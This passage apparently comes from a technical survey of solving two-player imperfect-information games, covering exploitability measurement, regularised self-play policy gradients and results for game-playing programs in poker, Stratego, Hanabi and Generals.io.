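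*Conservative Policy Iteration for Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, 2026) keeps one policy for each player and improves both at the occupancy states that these policies reach, with some random exploration, instead of trying to cover the space of occupancy states. Each improvement changes the current policy only partly. Escudie et al. acknowledge that the game they use for these improvements is not strictly a lossless reduction, and they prove convergence to an equilibrium only under additional assumptions.

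This method can handle much longer games. On a 100-step radio-channel game, it took 1,920 seconds and reached an exploitability of 0.03, while CFR+ took 10,042 seconds and reached 0.2. PBVI did not finish within the time limit. On ten-step Adversarial Tiger, however, PBVI reached a lower exploitability, 0.18 against 0.24, in a similar time.

Timings from different papers are not comparable. On ten-step Adversarial Tiger, the same 2025 version of PBVI has an exploitability of 0.05 after 7,648 seconds in the paper on the sequential method, but 0.18 after 956 seconds in the paper on policy iteration. The policy iteration paper does not test its method against sequential PBVI, so it is unclear which is better on games that both can solve.

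Even with fast updates, the planner has to represent a continuous space of distributions. In the referee's card game, a public belief state contains 104 probabilities, one for each card each player could hold, and a single action contains 156 probabilities. Poker programs can handle distributions of this size because the betting is public and only the cards are private. Brown and colleagues consider ReBeL impractical for Recon Chess, a form of chess with very little common knowledge, because the input to its neural networks grows with the number of private histories consistent with the public information.

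## Experiments that measure how far a policy can be exploited

Theorems show that some policies are unsafe, but they don't show how much a particular program loses to an opponent who has found its weaknesses. Researchers have measured this for search programs, learning programs and equilibrium solvers, and the methods with the strongest guarantees don't always do best. Some learning algorithms designed for a single agent do surprisingly well in games if they can randomise and something keeps them from becoming predictable.

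### Why the measurement should be exact

A policy's results against one opponent are a poor guide to how it will do against others. A player who always chooses rock beats one who always chooses scissors, but loses every time to paper. Schmid explains that a worst-case test is appealing because a player with an optimal policy who takes both seats equally often cannot lose on average to anyone, so nobody has to guess which opponents it will meet. Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of this guarantee. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, an exploitability of 1 means that a best responder wins every game from either seat.

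One way to estimate exploitability without much computation is to train a second program to beat the policy being tested. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for games that are too large for an exact calculation, and notes that the result is only a lower bound because the trained opponent may miss a weakness. If the trained opponent wins 0.1 per game, a perfect opponent might also win 0.1, or it might win 0.9.

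Measuring exploitability exactly requires computing a true best response, which means covering every information set in the game. In Liar's Dice, two players roll dice in secret and take turns making increasingly high claims about all the dice on the table, until one accuses the other of lying. With two four-sided dice each, the standard software library OpenSpiel takes 527 seconds to compute a best response. With two five-sided dice each, it runs out of memory on a machine with 256 GB. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) complete the same computations in 0.45 and 11 seconds. They use the sequence form, which is about a thousand times more compact than the game tree, and generate the payoff matrix piece by piece instead of storing it.

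Exploitability can still be measured exactly only in fairly small games. In *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Fan and Farina (2026) describe Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player as the largest version they could measure exactly. The Chinese card game Dou Dizhu has at least $10^{53}$ information sets, so researchers can compare programs only by having them play matches.

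Exploitability is easy to measure in very small games, but these games test the wrong skill. Much of the earlier research used Leduc poker, which has 936 information sets. To do well in it, a program must learn precise probabilities for a few recurring situations. Rudolph and colleagues argue that in a large game, a program must play reasonably well in a vast number of situations it has never met.

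### Searching over sampled hidden states

To handle hidden information, a chess-style search program can sample the hidden cards many times, solve each sampled deal as if every player could see all the cards, and take the action with the best average result. Because this general kind of search needs no training, *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020) recommends considering it for military simulations.

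Solving each sample separately leads to *strategy fusion*, an error in which the search chooses different actions in situations that the player cannot tell apart. Suppose a prize worth 1 is behind the left or the right door with equal probability. A player can accept 0.6 now, or refuse and then open one door. Each sample fixes the prize's location, so the search always opens the correct door and values refusing at 1. The player has to open the same door in both cases, so refusing is actually worth 0.5. More samples don't help, because every sample gives a value of 1.

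This example has no opponent, so strategy fusion can also occur outside games. A correct POMDP solver avoids it by choosing one action for the whole belief.

Another fault of the method in games is that the opponent also sees all the cards in each sampled deal, so bluffing looks pointless. Kuhn poker shows the effect of both faults. Suppose player 1 has the queen and considers checking. If the sampled opponent has the jack, both players check and player 1 wins 1 chip. If the opponent has the king and bets, player 1 folds and loses 1 chip. The search therefore values checking at 0, because player 1 folds only against the king in the sampled deals. At equilibrium, player 1 loses an average of a third of a chip with the queen.

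If the search samples the opponent's two possible cards equally often at every decision, its policies in Kuhn poker are as follows:

- Player 1 checks with the jack and the queen, and calls a later bet with the queen but not with the jack.
- Player 2 never bluffs with the jack, and always calls a bet with the queen.
- With the king, some choices are ties.

A player who bets is more likely to hold the king than the jack. Calling with the queen looks right when the two cards are treated as equally likely, because it wins 2 against a jack and loses 2 against a king, for an average of 0, while folding loses 1. However the search breaks ties, a best responder wins a sixth of a chip per hand from either seat, so the exploitability is 1/6, the lowest that any pair of deterministic policies can reach.

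A more careful search keeps one set of statistics for each information set, which removes the strategy fusion. But it still looks for the best action against the opponent's current play, so its policy can keep changing as the opponent's does. In 2015, Johannes Heinrich and David Silver reported that such a search diverged in Kuhn and Leduc poker when trained by self-play, where a program plays against copies of itself. A variant that mixed in its own average policy approached an equilibrium.

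### Learning by self-play

*Reinforcement learning* programs improve their policies by trial and error, using the rewards they receive. *Value-based* learners estimate the value of each action and choose the action with the highest estimate. Rudolph and colleagues point out that some of these learners cannot represent a random policy. They therefore can't reach a low exploitability in a game such as rock-paper-scissors, however long they train.

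Heinrich and Silver's 2016 algorithm, *neural fictitious self-play* (NFSP), works around this by training two neural networks. One is a value-based learner that looks for a best response to the opponent. The other learns to imitate the program's past best responses, which approximates the average policy that fictitious play needs. Heinrich and Silver reported that NFSP approached an equilibrium in Leduc poker, while common reinforcement learning methods diverged. Other researchers combined neural networks with double oracle in PSRO, and with counterfactual regret minimisation in algorithms such as ESCHER.

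*Policy-gradient* learners adjust action probabilities directly. After playing some games, they raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lower the others. They can represent random policies, but in self-play they tend to cycle. In matching pennies, a matcher who sees many heads plays heads more often, the mismatcher responds by playing tails more often, the matcher then switches towards tails, and the cycle continues. For this reason, many researchers considered policy gradients unsound for games with hidden information and used them only as a weak baseline.

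### Seven algorithms on five games

Rudolph and colleagues suspected that the baseline was weak because nobody had tuned it properly. They compared seven algorithms:

- NFSP, PSRO and ESCHER;
- Regularised Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), an unusual policy-gradient method designed for games;
- three generic policy-gradient methods: PPO, which is a standard choice for single-agent problems, its relative PPG, and magnetic mirror descent (MMD).

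The experiments used Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player, and four board games with hidden moves, which were Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, Dark Hex and an "abrupt" version of each. Liar's Dice in this form has 52.4 million information sets by Fan and Farina's count. Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe is noughts and crosses in which players cannot see each other's marks. In Dark Hex, player 1 tries to connect the top and bottom of a three-by-three board of hexagons and player 2 tries to connect the sides, without seeing each other's pieces. A player who tries an occupied cell learns that it is taken and tries another, except in the abrupt versions, where the player loses the turn.

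| Game | Information sets | Value for player 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | 6.07 million | 1.000 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.33 million | 0.384 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 5.99 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.31 million | 0.550 |

The value of 1 for Dark Hex means that player 1 can always win. Rudolph and colleagues found a deterministic winning policy, which gives player 1 a list of cells to try in order at each turn. Neither player has to randomise in that game, even though the moves are hidden. The policy doesn't work in the abrupt version, where a player loses the turn after a failed attempt.

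For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 combinations of settings with three random seeds each, for a total of 5,250 training runs. They then retrained each of the five best combinations with ten new seeds, which added 1,750 runs. The new seeds matter because a combination may have ranked among the best partly by luck. Every run lasted ten million steps, and the whole experiment took more than 345,000 hours of processor time.

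The three generic methods had the lowest exploitability and were roughly equal. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER and PSRO were uncompetitive everywhere, except that some PSRO runs found an equilibrium in Dark Hex, where a single winning policy for player 1 is enough. Direct matches between the programs gave a similar ranking.

Rudolph and colleagues mostly plot their results, but they give numbers for some methods. The table collects those numbers for two games. The last three rows are *tabular* solvers, which are given the rules and store a separate entry for every information set.

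| Method | Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | Abrupt Dark Hex |
|---|---|---|
| PSRO, median of 50 settings | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| PSRO, level reached by the best tenth of settings | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| MMD, estimated with a trained opponent | about 0.14 | about 0.20 |
| Fictitious play, 512 iterations | 0.102 | 0.193 |
| CFR, 512 iterations | 0.011 | 0.030 |
| Discounted CFR, 512 iterations | 0.0004 | 0.0010 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The figures for MMD are lower bounds, and the formula given for the tabular solvers adds the gains from the two seats instead of averaging them, so those figures may be twice as large as on the scale used here. But the differences between rows are too large for this to matter much. A typical PSRO policy loses almost every game to a best responder. MMD policies are far less exploitable, but still much more exploitable than those a good tabular solver finds in games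 small enough for one.

PSRO did worse when each best response was trained on 20 times as many games. The exploitability reached by the best tenth of settings rose from 0.79 to 0.88 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and from 0.75 to 0.93 in Abrupt Dark Hex, probably because the total number of steps was fixed, so PSRO could train fewer best responses.

#### How far the result generalises

Rudolph and colleagues say that they have not established their hypothesis. The four board games they tested are similar, since all have hidden moves, no dice or cards, a three-by-three board and no reward before the end. The experiment left out the dozens of newer variants of NFSP and PSRO. The hyperparameter search tried most values only within a factor of eight of their defaults, and exploitability was still falling after ten million steps.

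The algorithms' starting settings were also slightly uneven. The three generic methods began with a larger bonus for randomising, taken from earlier research on MMD in similar games, while the others began with the defaults in their published code. Rudolph and colleagues expected the other algorithms to lose, so they ask readers to scrutinise the tuning, and they published all the runs.

The NFSP and PSRO programs in the large study used value-based learners to find best responses, which might have weakened their results. Yu and colleagues later used PPO to find the best responses instead. Both algorithms still often learned more slowly than regularised policy gradients, and in some games they never caught up.

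### How regularisation stops the cycling

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, introduced magnetic mirror descent and showed that it could compete with CFR in small games, which they describe as a first for a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. At each decision, it replaces the current policy $\pi_t$ with

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a) - \alpha K(\pi,\rho) - K(\pi,\pi_t)/\eta\Big]$$

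Here $q(a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$, and $K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The first term favours actions with higher estimated value. The second pulls the policy towards a fixed policy $\rho$, the "magnet", which is usually uniformly random. The third keeps each change to the policy small. With a uniform magnet, the second term equals an entropy bonus up to a constant.

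Solving the maximisation gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \;\propto\; \big[\pi_t(a)\,\rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta q(a)}\big]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}$$

In matching pennies, write $x$ for the logarithm of the matcher's odds of showing heads and $y$ for the mismatcher's. Both are 0 at the equilibrium. Close to it, and with a uniform magnet, the update is approximately

$$x' = \frac{x+\eta y}{1+\alpha\eta}, \qquad y' = \frac{y-\eta x}{1+\alpha\eta}$$

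The matcher moves towards what the mismatcher is doing and the mismatcher moves away, so the point $(x,y)$ circles the equilibrium. Adding the squares shows that each step multiplies its distance from the equilibrium by

$$\frac{\sqrt{1+\eta^2}}{1+\alpha\eta}$$

Without the magnet, $\alpha$ is 0 and this factor is greater than 1, so the players spiral outwards. With $\eta = 0.1$, after 100 steps they are about 1.6 times as far from the equilibrium as when they started. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the factor is less than 1, and after 100 steps the distance is less than a quarter of its initial value.

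PPO and PPG both raise the expected reward, limit how much each update changes the policy and can include an entropy bonus, but programmers usually set the bonus's coefficient very low. Rudolph and colleagues found the lowest average exploitability with coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2, while the PPO defaults in seven widely used libraries range from 0 to 0.01. Low values make sense in single-agent problems, where a deterministic policy can be optimal. In a game they can bring back the cycling, which may explain much of PPO's poor reputation.

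#### The price of a fixed magnet

The magnet also pulls the policy away from the true equilibrium. Once the update has converged, the probabilities at a decision satisfy $\pi(a) \propto \rho(a)\,e^{q(a)/\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the magnet is uniform, an action worth 0.1 less than the best one still gets 37% as much probability. Holeček and Lisý (2026) note in *NashDreamer* that MMD is therefore guaranteed to converge to a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which players make small mistakes more often than large ones, and that some exploitability remains.

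The obvious remedy is to move the magnet, as Yu and colleagues do in NashPG. The algorithm trains against a fixed magnet for a while, then replaces the magnet with its current policy and repeats. They prove that an idealised version gets closer to an equilibrium in every round, but the version with neural networks has no such guarantee.

Exploitability was computed exactly in tests on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and the abrupt versions of Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. NashPG was comparable to MMD in Kuhn poker and typically less exploitable in the other games. In the two poker games, training noise disrupted learning when the regularization strength $\alpha$ was too small. When $\alpha$ was too large, MMD settled further from the equilibrium, while NashPG only learned more slowly. R-NaD also moves its magnet, and Yu and colleagues found that replacing its unusual update rule with PPO closed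 most of the gap to NashPG in larger games, though it could make results worse in the smallest ones.

A uniform magnet can be a poor choice if many of the available actions are bad. *EMAgnet* (2026) shows this by adding a "forfeit" action to every decision in Kuhn poker, a small bidding game and a version of rock-paper-scissors. Forfeiting is worse than any normal result, but a uniform magnet pulls the player towards it throughout training. A magnet that follows a running average of the learner's past networks gradually stops pulling the player towards forfeiting, and it gave the lowest final exploitability in all three games.

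If the magnet works by stopping cycles, it should be unnecessary in games where self-play doesn't cycle. *GARIP* (2026) tested this on board games without hidden information by measuring how often a newly trained opponent beat the finished policy. A moving reference policy helped in games where plain self-play cycled. In a game without cycling, plain self-play produced the policy that was hardest to exploit, which the trained opponent beat only 25% of the time.

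### Noise that does not fade

Even with the right amount of regularisation, a method from single-agent learning can rely on an assumption that does not hold in games. PPO estimates how much better an action was than the player's average, partly from what happened later in the same game. If later actions are random, the estimate is noisy. A single agent randomises mainly to explore, so this noise fades as the agent settles on its best actions. Fan and Farina point out that players in a game may still have to randomise at equilibrium, so the noise remains.

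In a sequential version of matching pennies, the matcher chooses first and the mismatcher chooses second without seeing the first coin. If the mismatcher tosses a fair coin, the matcher's expected payoff from showing heads is exactly 0. But each game ends in +1 or −1, and PPO's usual advantage estimator can attribute that random result to the matcher's choice, even if it uses the exact value of every position.

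Fan and Farina's program VRPO removes this noise by averaging. During training only, a second network takes both players' information as input and estimates the outcome of each action the mismatcher could take. The average of these estimates, weighted by the action probabilities, is 0 in every game, which is the correct value.

Tests of VRPO on Liar's Dice, Abrupt Dark Hex and Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe used five seeds and 2,000 rounds of training on 2,048 games each. In all three games, VRPO's exact exploitability was more than 15% below that of tuned versions of PPO, MMD and PPG, and it used about 5% more computation. The tuned versions did better than in the study by Rudolph and colleagues, so that study's figures understate what generic policy gradients can achieve.

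### Which single-agent methods work in games

In two-player zero-sum games, these experiments support one single-agent method, policy-gradient learning in self-play, with randomised policies, small steps and more regularisation than a single agent would need. As Yu and colleagues explain, each update is an ordinary single-agent update in the POMDP that the opponent's current policy creates. But the opponent's policy changes after every update, so the learner never finishes solving any of these POMDPs. If it did, it could learn a deterministic best response and lose the protection that randomising gives it.

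The results don't show that it is safe to use POMDP planners that assume a fixed opponent and return one deterministic policy, value-based learners that always pick the highest estimate, searches that solve each sampled deal separately, or policy gradients without enough regularisation.

Many single-agent programs learn a model that predicts the results of their actions, then practise inside it. Holeček and Lisý tried this in a version of rock-paper-scissors where payoffs double whenever someone plays paper. A model given both players' actions during training learned the payoffs perfectly. A model given only one player's actions had a larger error after training than before, because the result of playing rock depends on what the opponent does, and the opponent kept changing its policy. A model that leaves out the opponent's actions describes the game against one particular opponent, much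 like a POMDP with the opponent built into it.

Using a model of the game can save time when the training data include both players' actions. In five benchmark games, Holeček and Lisý's program needed to play fewer real games early in training than the same kind of learner without a model.

### A game of tag with a planner as the exploiter

All the games so far have finitely many positions. Becker and Sunberg tested their combination of CFR and POMDP techniques on a game of tag in continuous space. A pursuer and an evader start at random points in a square with sides of 0.5. At each step, both players move in one of six directions and then learn only which quadrant the other is in, such as "ahead and to the left". The pursuer takes 1 point from the evader if it gets within 0.1 of it.

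Their program stores the game as a *conditional distribution information set tree*, which it builds as follows:

1. The root holds 100 *particles*, which are randomly chosen starting states.
2. For each joint action, the program draws a new state for every particle from the transition probabilities.
3. For each joint observation, it multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of that observation. The weighted particles approximate the distribution over states, given everything that both players have done and seen.
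4. It groups the nodes at which a player has the same history into information sets.

Each distribution belongs to a complete joint history, so the program can use the particle methods of POMDP solvers without first knowing what the opponent will do.

With six directions for each player and five steps, the game has more than 60 million sequences of joint moves, before counting observations. The program uses a version of CFR that tries all of one player's actions but samples the opponent's actions and the observations, so each pass follows about $6^5 = 7{,}776$ lines of play. Becker and Sunberg ran 1,000 iterations and repeated the whole procedure 100 times because both the tree and the solution depend on random samples.

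The resulting policies were highly random, with both players spreading their movements over many directions. Becker and Sunberg describe this as deception that a POMDP planner could not choose. To estimate how exploitable the policies were, they used POMCP, a POMDP planner, as the opponent. A POMDP planner suits this role because the policy it plays against is fixed.

The experiment did not measure the exploitability of a planner's own policy, however. It shows that the method can find random policies in a continuous game, but not how much a pursuer or evader guided by POMCP would lose against an opponent that had learned how it plays. POMCP is also an approximate planner, so the exploitability it finds is a lower bound, as with any trained opponent.

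Becker and Sunberg's convergence theorem can't fill this gap. It bounds the probability of a large error by an expression that includes the factor $(4C)^{D+1}$, where $C$ is the number of particles and $D$ the number of steps. For 100 particles and five steps, this factor is about $4 \times 10^{15}$, and the other terms are not nearly small enough to bring the bound below 1. Becker and Sunberg call the bounds "extremely loose". The theorem shows that the method works with enough particles, but it gives no useful bound for a run with 100.

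## Matches against people in large games

Nobody can compute an exact best response in full-size poker or Stratego, so researchers test programs in matches against people. A match measures how well a policy does against those people, not how exploitable it is. Programs now beat the best human players in several of these games, but opponents designed to find weaknesses have exposed large ones in some strong programs.

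### From poker to Stratego

In Texas hold'em, each player has one of 1,326 possible two-card private hands, and everyone sees the betting. A program can therefore keep a probability for every hand each player might hold, and plan over these public belief states. *DeepStack* (2017) describes a program that uses this method to play the two-player no-limit game at expert level. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Libratus beat top professionals at the same game.

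Stratego has far more hidden information. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of various ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. Players learn the rank of an opponent's piece only when it fights. There are more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements, and a computer checking a trillion per second would need about 30 trillion years to check them all.

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepNash, a program that avoided this problem by using a neural network to pick each move directly, without search. DeepMind trained the network through self-play with the R-NaD algorithm. DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon and reached the site's top three.

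Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, doubt that this result reflects top human play. Most strong players had already left Gravon. DeepNash's opponents also did not know that they were facing a program with a fixed policy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. Sokota and colleagues built a rival program and so may be biased, but later results from the 2023 Stratego World Championship support them. DeepNash won 19 demonstration games there and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who tried it beat it.

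### How Ataraxos chooses a move

The rival program, Ataraxos, has three parts:

1. A *policy and value network* proposes moves and predicts the result of the game from what one player can see. In Stratego, a second network arranges the pieces before play.
2. A *belief network* guesses the opponent's hidden pieces.
3. A *search* adjusts the policy for the current position before each move.

The policy learns in self-play through the kind of regularised updates that stop players from cycling. The regularisation strength and step size both start large and shrink during training. Sokota and colleagues found that the program stayed weak if they reduced the regularisation too slowly. If they reduced it too fast, the program improved quickly but then lost most of its randomness, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit.

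The belief network learns from games that the finished policy plays against itself, in which the training program has access to every piece's true identity. The network predicts the hidden pieces one at a time, using its earlier predictions to help make each new one. Ataraxos can therefore sample a plausible set of identities for the opponent's hidden pieces without listing every possible set.

As in the hiding game, the right belief depends on the opponent's policy, and the belief network was trained only on opponents who play like Ataraxos. For example, Ataraxos surrounds its flag with bombs in about two-thirds of its games. A belief network that has learned this frequency correctly will start each game by giving that setup a probability of about two-thirds, even against a person who always uses it. To make the network more reliable against unfamiliar opponents, Sokota and colleagues randomly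 switch off parts of it during training.

Before each move, the search goes through four steps:

1. It draws possible enemy armies from the belief network.
2. It plays out each candidate move against these armies for up to 40 moves, with the move network choosing for both sides.
3. It averages the predicted results at the positions it reaches.
4. It uses these averages to make one more regularised update to the policy, for this position only, and draws a move at random from the result.

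Older searches that sample the hidden cards and then solve each deal with all the cards face up assign no value to bluffing. Ataraxos avoids this problem because its simulated players choose moves with the same network used in real games, which receives only the information a player could see.

The search also adjusts the network's move probabilities instead of treating its simulated opponent as fixed and playing a best response to it. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the network gives two moves equal probability. If the search values one of them 0.01 higher, the update makes that move only about 1.6 times as likely as the other.

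Sokota and colleagues tested the search without the term that keeps the new policy close to the network's. The same difference of 0.01 then makes the better move about 150 times as likely, so the search almost always plays the move that looks best against its own network, much as a POMDP planner would. The table shows the effect on Elo, a rating of playing strength.

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo |
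|---|---|
| Full search | 2218 |
| Search with beliefs that assume a randomly playing opponent | 2148 |
| Network alone, without search | 2095 |
| Search without the term that keeps it close to the network | 1733 |

The unrestrained search did far worse than no search, while crude beliefs did much less harm. Sokota and colleagues explain that the unrestrained search exploited peculiarities of its own network that other opponents do not share. They did not retune the other settings for this test, so a better-tuned version might lose less. Still, the result is a rare direct measurement of how much damage optimising against one assumed opponent does in a very large game.

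### Results against Stratego champions

Pim Niemeijer has won four Stratego world championships and spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. He played 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks and won one. He had time to prepare between games, knew that the program would not adapt to him, and earned an extra $100 for each win.

Sokota and colleagues also built a version for Barrage, a form of Stratego with eight pieces a side. The belief network for that game was not ready when the matches began, so the first three opponents faced the policy network without search.

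| Game | Opponent | Won by Ataraxos | Lost | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | Pim Niemeijer | 15 | 1 | 4 |
| Stratego | Visitors to the 2025 World Championship | 38 | 2 | 0 |
| Barrage, no search | Axel Hangg, ranked fourth | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Barrage, no search | Sébastien Crot, ranked third | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Barrage, no search | Pim Niemeijer, ranked first | 26 | 21 | 3 |
| Barrage, with search | Pim Niemeijer | 31 | 14 | 5 |

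If Ataraxos and Niemeijer were equally strong and the Stratego games were independent, the program would have about a 1 in 3,900 chance of winning at least 15 of the 16 games that were not drawn. The games were not independent, because Niemeijer could change his tactics between them, but that should have helped him. Experience should also have helped him in his second Barrage series, since he had already played 50 games against a program that arranged its pieces by the same method, but he did worse than before.

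Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million at 2025 prices. DeepNash trained on about 5.5 billion games, and Ataraxos trained on 160 million. The two programs have never played each other. DeepMind declined a match because the DeepNash code no longer works.

### A cooperative game and a team game

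The same three parts also work in games that are not two-player contests. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. They try to play the cards in order, for a maximum score of 25. Ataraxos set a new record for every number of players from two to five, over 10,000 games each:

| Players | Average score | Perfect games |
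|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.65 | 78% |
| 3 | 24.86 | 90% |
| 4 | 24.85 | 88% |
| 5 | 24.41 | 58% |

Exploitability does not matter in Hanabi, because no player gains when another does badly. Training the belief network on the program's own games helps here, because the partners play almost as the network predicts. Ataraxos played every seat in the games that produced these scores, so they do not measure how well it would cooperate with an unfamiliar partner who interprets hints differently.

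In the Chinese card game dou dizhu, a landlord plays alone against two peasants, who cannot see each other's cards. Ataraxos played 10,000 deals against each of two earlier programs, swapping roles on every deal. It beat PerfectDou, the previous best, by an average of 0.20 points and DouZero by 0.35. Without search, the margins were 0.15 and 0.29. Because these matches were between programs, they do not show how Ataraxos compares with the best people. They also do not test whether the two peasants randomise together, as a team with private information may have to.

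### Plain self-play in Generals.io

Ataraxos still needs a belief network and a search, but the agent in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) uses neither. In Generals.io, two players expand their armies across a grid and try to capture each other's base, called the general. Each player sees only their own cells and the cells next to them, along with a scoreboard of both players' total land and army. Both move at the same time, every half second. The paper models the game as a POSG.

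The agent learned with the single-agent method PPO, plus a bonus for randomising. It trained only against its current self, and its only reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Early in training, the two generals started close together, because an untrained agent moving at random would almost never find a distant general. Training took seven days on four GPUs.

The agent then played on the game's public ranking ladder for two months without further training. It finished first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%. It also beat the two highest-rated human players, Mithraaaa by 189 games to 67 and shimatetsu by 32 to 18, in totals that include a few later games.

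The second record is weaker evidence than the first, because two equal players would produce a result at least that one-sided about 3% of the time. Straka and colleagues also recalculated everyone's rating in six ways from all 173,776 ranked games of the period, and the agent came first each time. The chance that any other player with at least 100 games was as good was below 5% in five of the six calculations and 11% in the sixth, which gives most weight to recent games.

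Plain self-play does not always work so well. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (Straka, 2026) describes an earlier agent that first learned to imitate people and then trained against copies of itself. It became extremely aggressive, which was enough to climb from about 150th to 100th place on the ladder, but players who knew how to defend could beat it. Adding rewards for land and army, and a small pool of past opponents, brought it into the top 25. The later agent needed neither, but it had a different network and trained on well over a thousand times as much experience.

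PPO, a single-agent method, might work in this game because it closely resembles magnetic mirror descent. Straka argues that PPO's limit on the size of each update plays the same role as a term in magnetic mirror descent, so PPO with a bonus for randomising is practically the same algorithm. However, the convergence theorem for magnetic mirror descent does not cover a neural network trained with PPO. The bonus's coefficient also falls from 0.05 to about 0.006 by the end of training, while values between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the lowest exploitability in earlier tests on board games. The best value may differ between games, but the small bonus is one reason to test this agent for weaknesses.

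Both programs are consistent with the theorems on when players need to randomise. They randomise their moves, use regularisation and keep changing the opponent they train against. They also show that strong play in a large game doesn't require a table of regrets, a list of every hidden possibility or a league of past opponents.

More specialised methods are still useful, though. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) built Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. It uses a new form of game-tree search that does not require working out everything the players know in common.

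### Opponents trained to find weaknesses

Poker supplies the clearest evidence that strong programs can be very exploitable. *Local best response* (LBR) is a simple method for attacking a poker program whose action probabilities are known:

1. It starts by treating every hand the program could hold as equally likely.
2. After each of the program's actions, it uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities.
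3. It picks its own action as if nobody would bet again in that hand.

Because LBR looks only one action ahead, its winnings are a lower bound on what a perfect opponent would win. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) applied it to leading programs, including the second and third best in that year's main computer poker competition. All of them were substantially more exploitable than a player who folds every hand, who loses an average of 0.75 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). Those that treated groups of similar hands as identical lost more than 3 big blinds per hand. Programs that kept all hands separate could consider only a few bet sizes, and LBR exploited that limit instead.

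LBR lost more than 0.35 big blinds per hand to DeepStack. *DeepStack* acknowledges that the program may be much less exploitable than the older programs, or that its weaknesses may take more than one step of planning to find.

A stronger test is to train an attacker against a frozen copy of the program. *OpenHoldem* (2020) includes this test for poker programs. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) builds such an attacker by combining learning with search. In small games, its estimates approach the true exploitability. In large games, the attacker learned to exploit weak and strong programs, including one based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go.

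*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tests Solly, a program for the bidding game Liar's Poker that learned with the same algorithm as DeepNash. A separate attacker was trained for each seat at the table. The attackers won about 1 unit per round against an early version of Solly and about 0.25 against later versions, so more training made Solly harder to exploit but did not remove its weaknesses.

Such failures can also occur in games without hidden information. According to Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026), people have found ways of playing Go that easily defeat a strong program, even though the same ways of playing would lose to a relative beginner. Ordinary strong opponents would never play that way, so matches against them would not reveal the weakness.

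Straka and colleagues report no test with a trained attacker, and the evidence for Ataraxos also comes from matches. A short match can easily miss a weakness. Suppose a program loses whenever its opponent tries one unusual plan, and opponents happen to try it in 1% of games. The chance that the plan never comes up is 82% in 20 games but about one in 100,000 in 1,147 games, so a long run on a public ladder is a much better test for weaknesses that people find by chance. But if people would never think of the plan, neither test is likely to reveal it, and an attacker that found it could win every game.

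Strong players who know that they face a fixed program deliberately look for its weaknesses, so their failures are more informative. Niemeijer knew this about his opponent, and the two leading Generals.io players knew that theirs was a program. Those two had played it nearly 300 times during the two months, yet it won 12 of the 15 games they played afterwards.

A program can widen its winning margin by taking advantage of its opponents' mistakes, so a wide margin is not a sign of low exploitability either. Murgoci and colleagues trained AlphaExploitem, a poker program that looks back over earlier hands, against a varied pool of weak opponents. It won more from weak play, including kinds it had not met in training, and did no worse against equilibrium players. The result against equilibrium players doesn't prove that the program is hard to exploit, because in Kuhn poker some easily exploited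 policies also do as well as possible against an equilibrium player.
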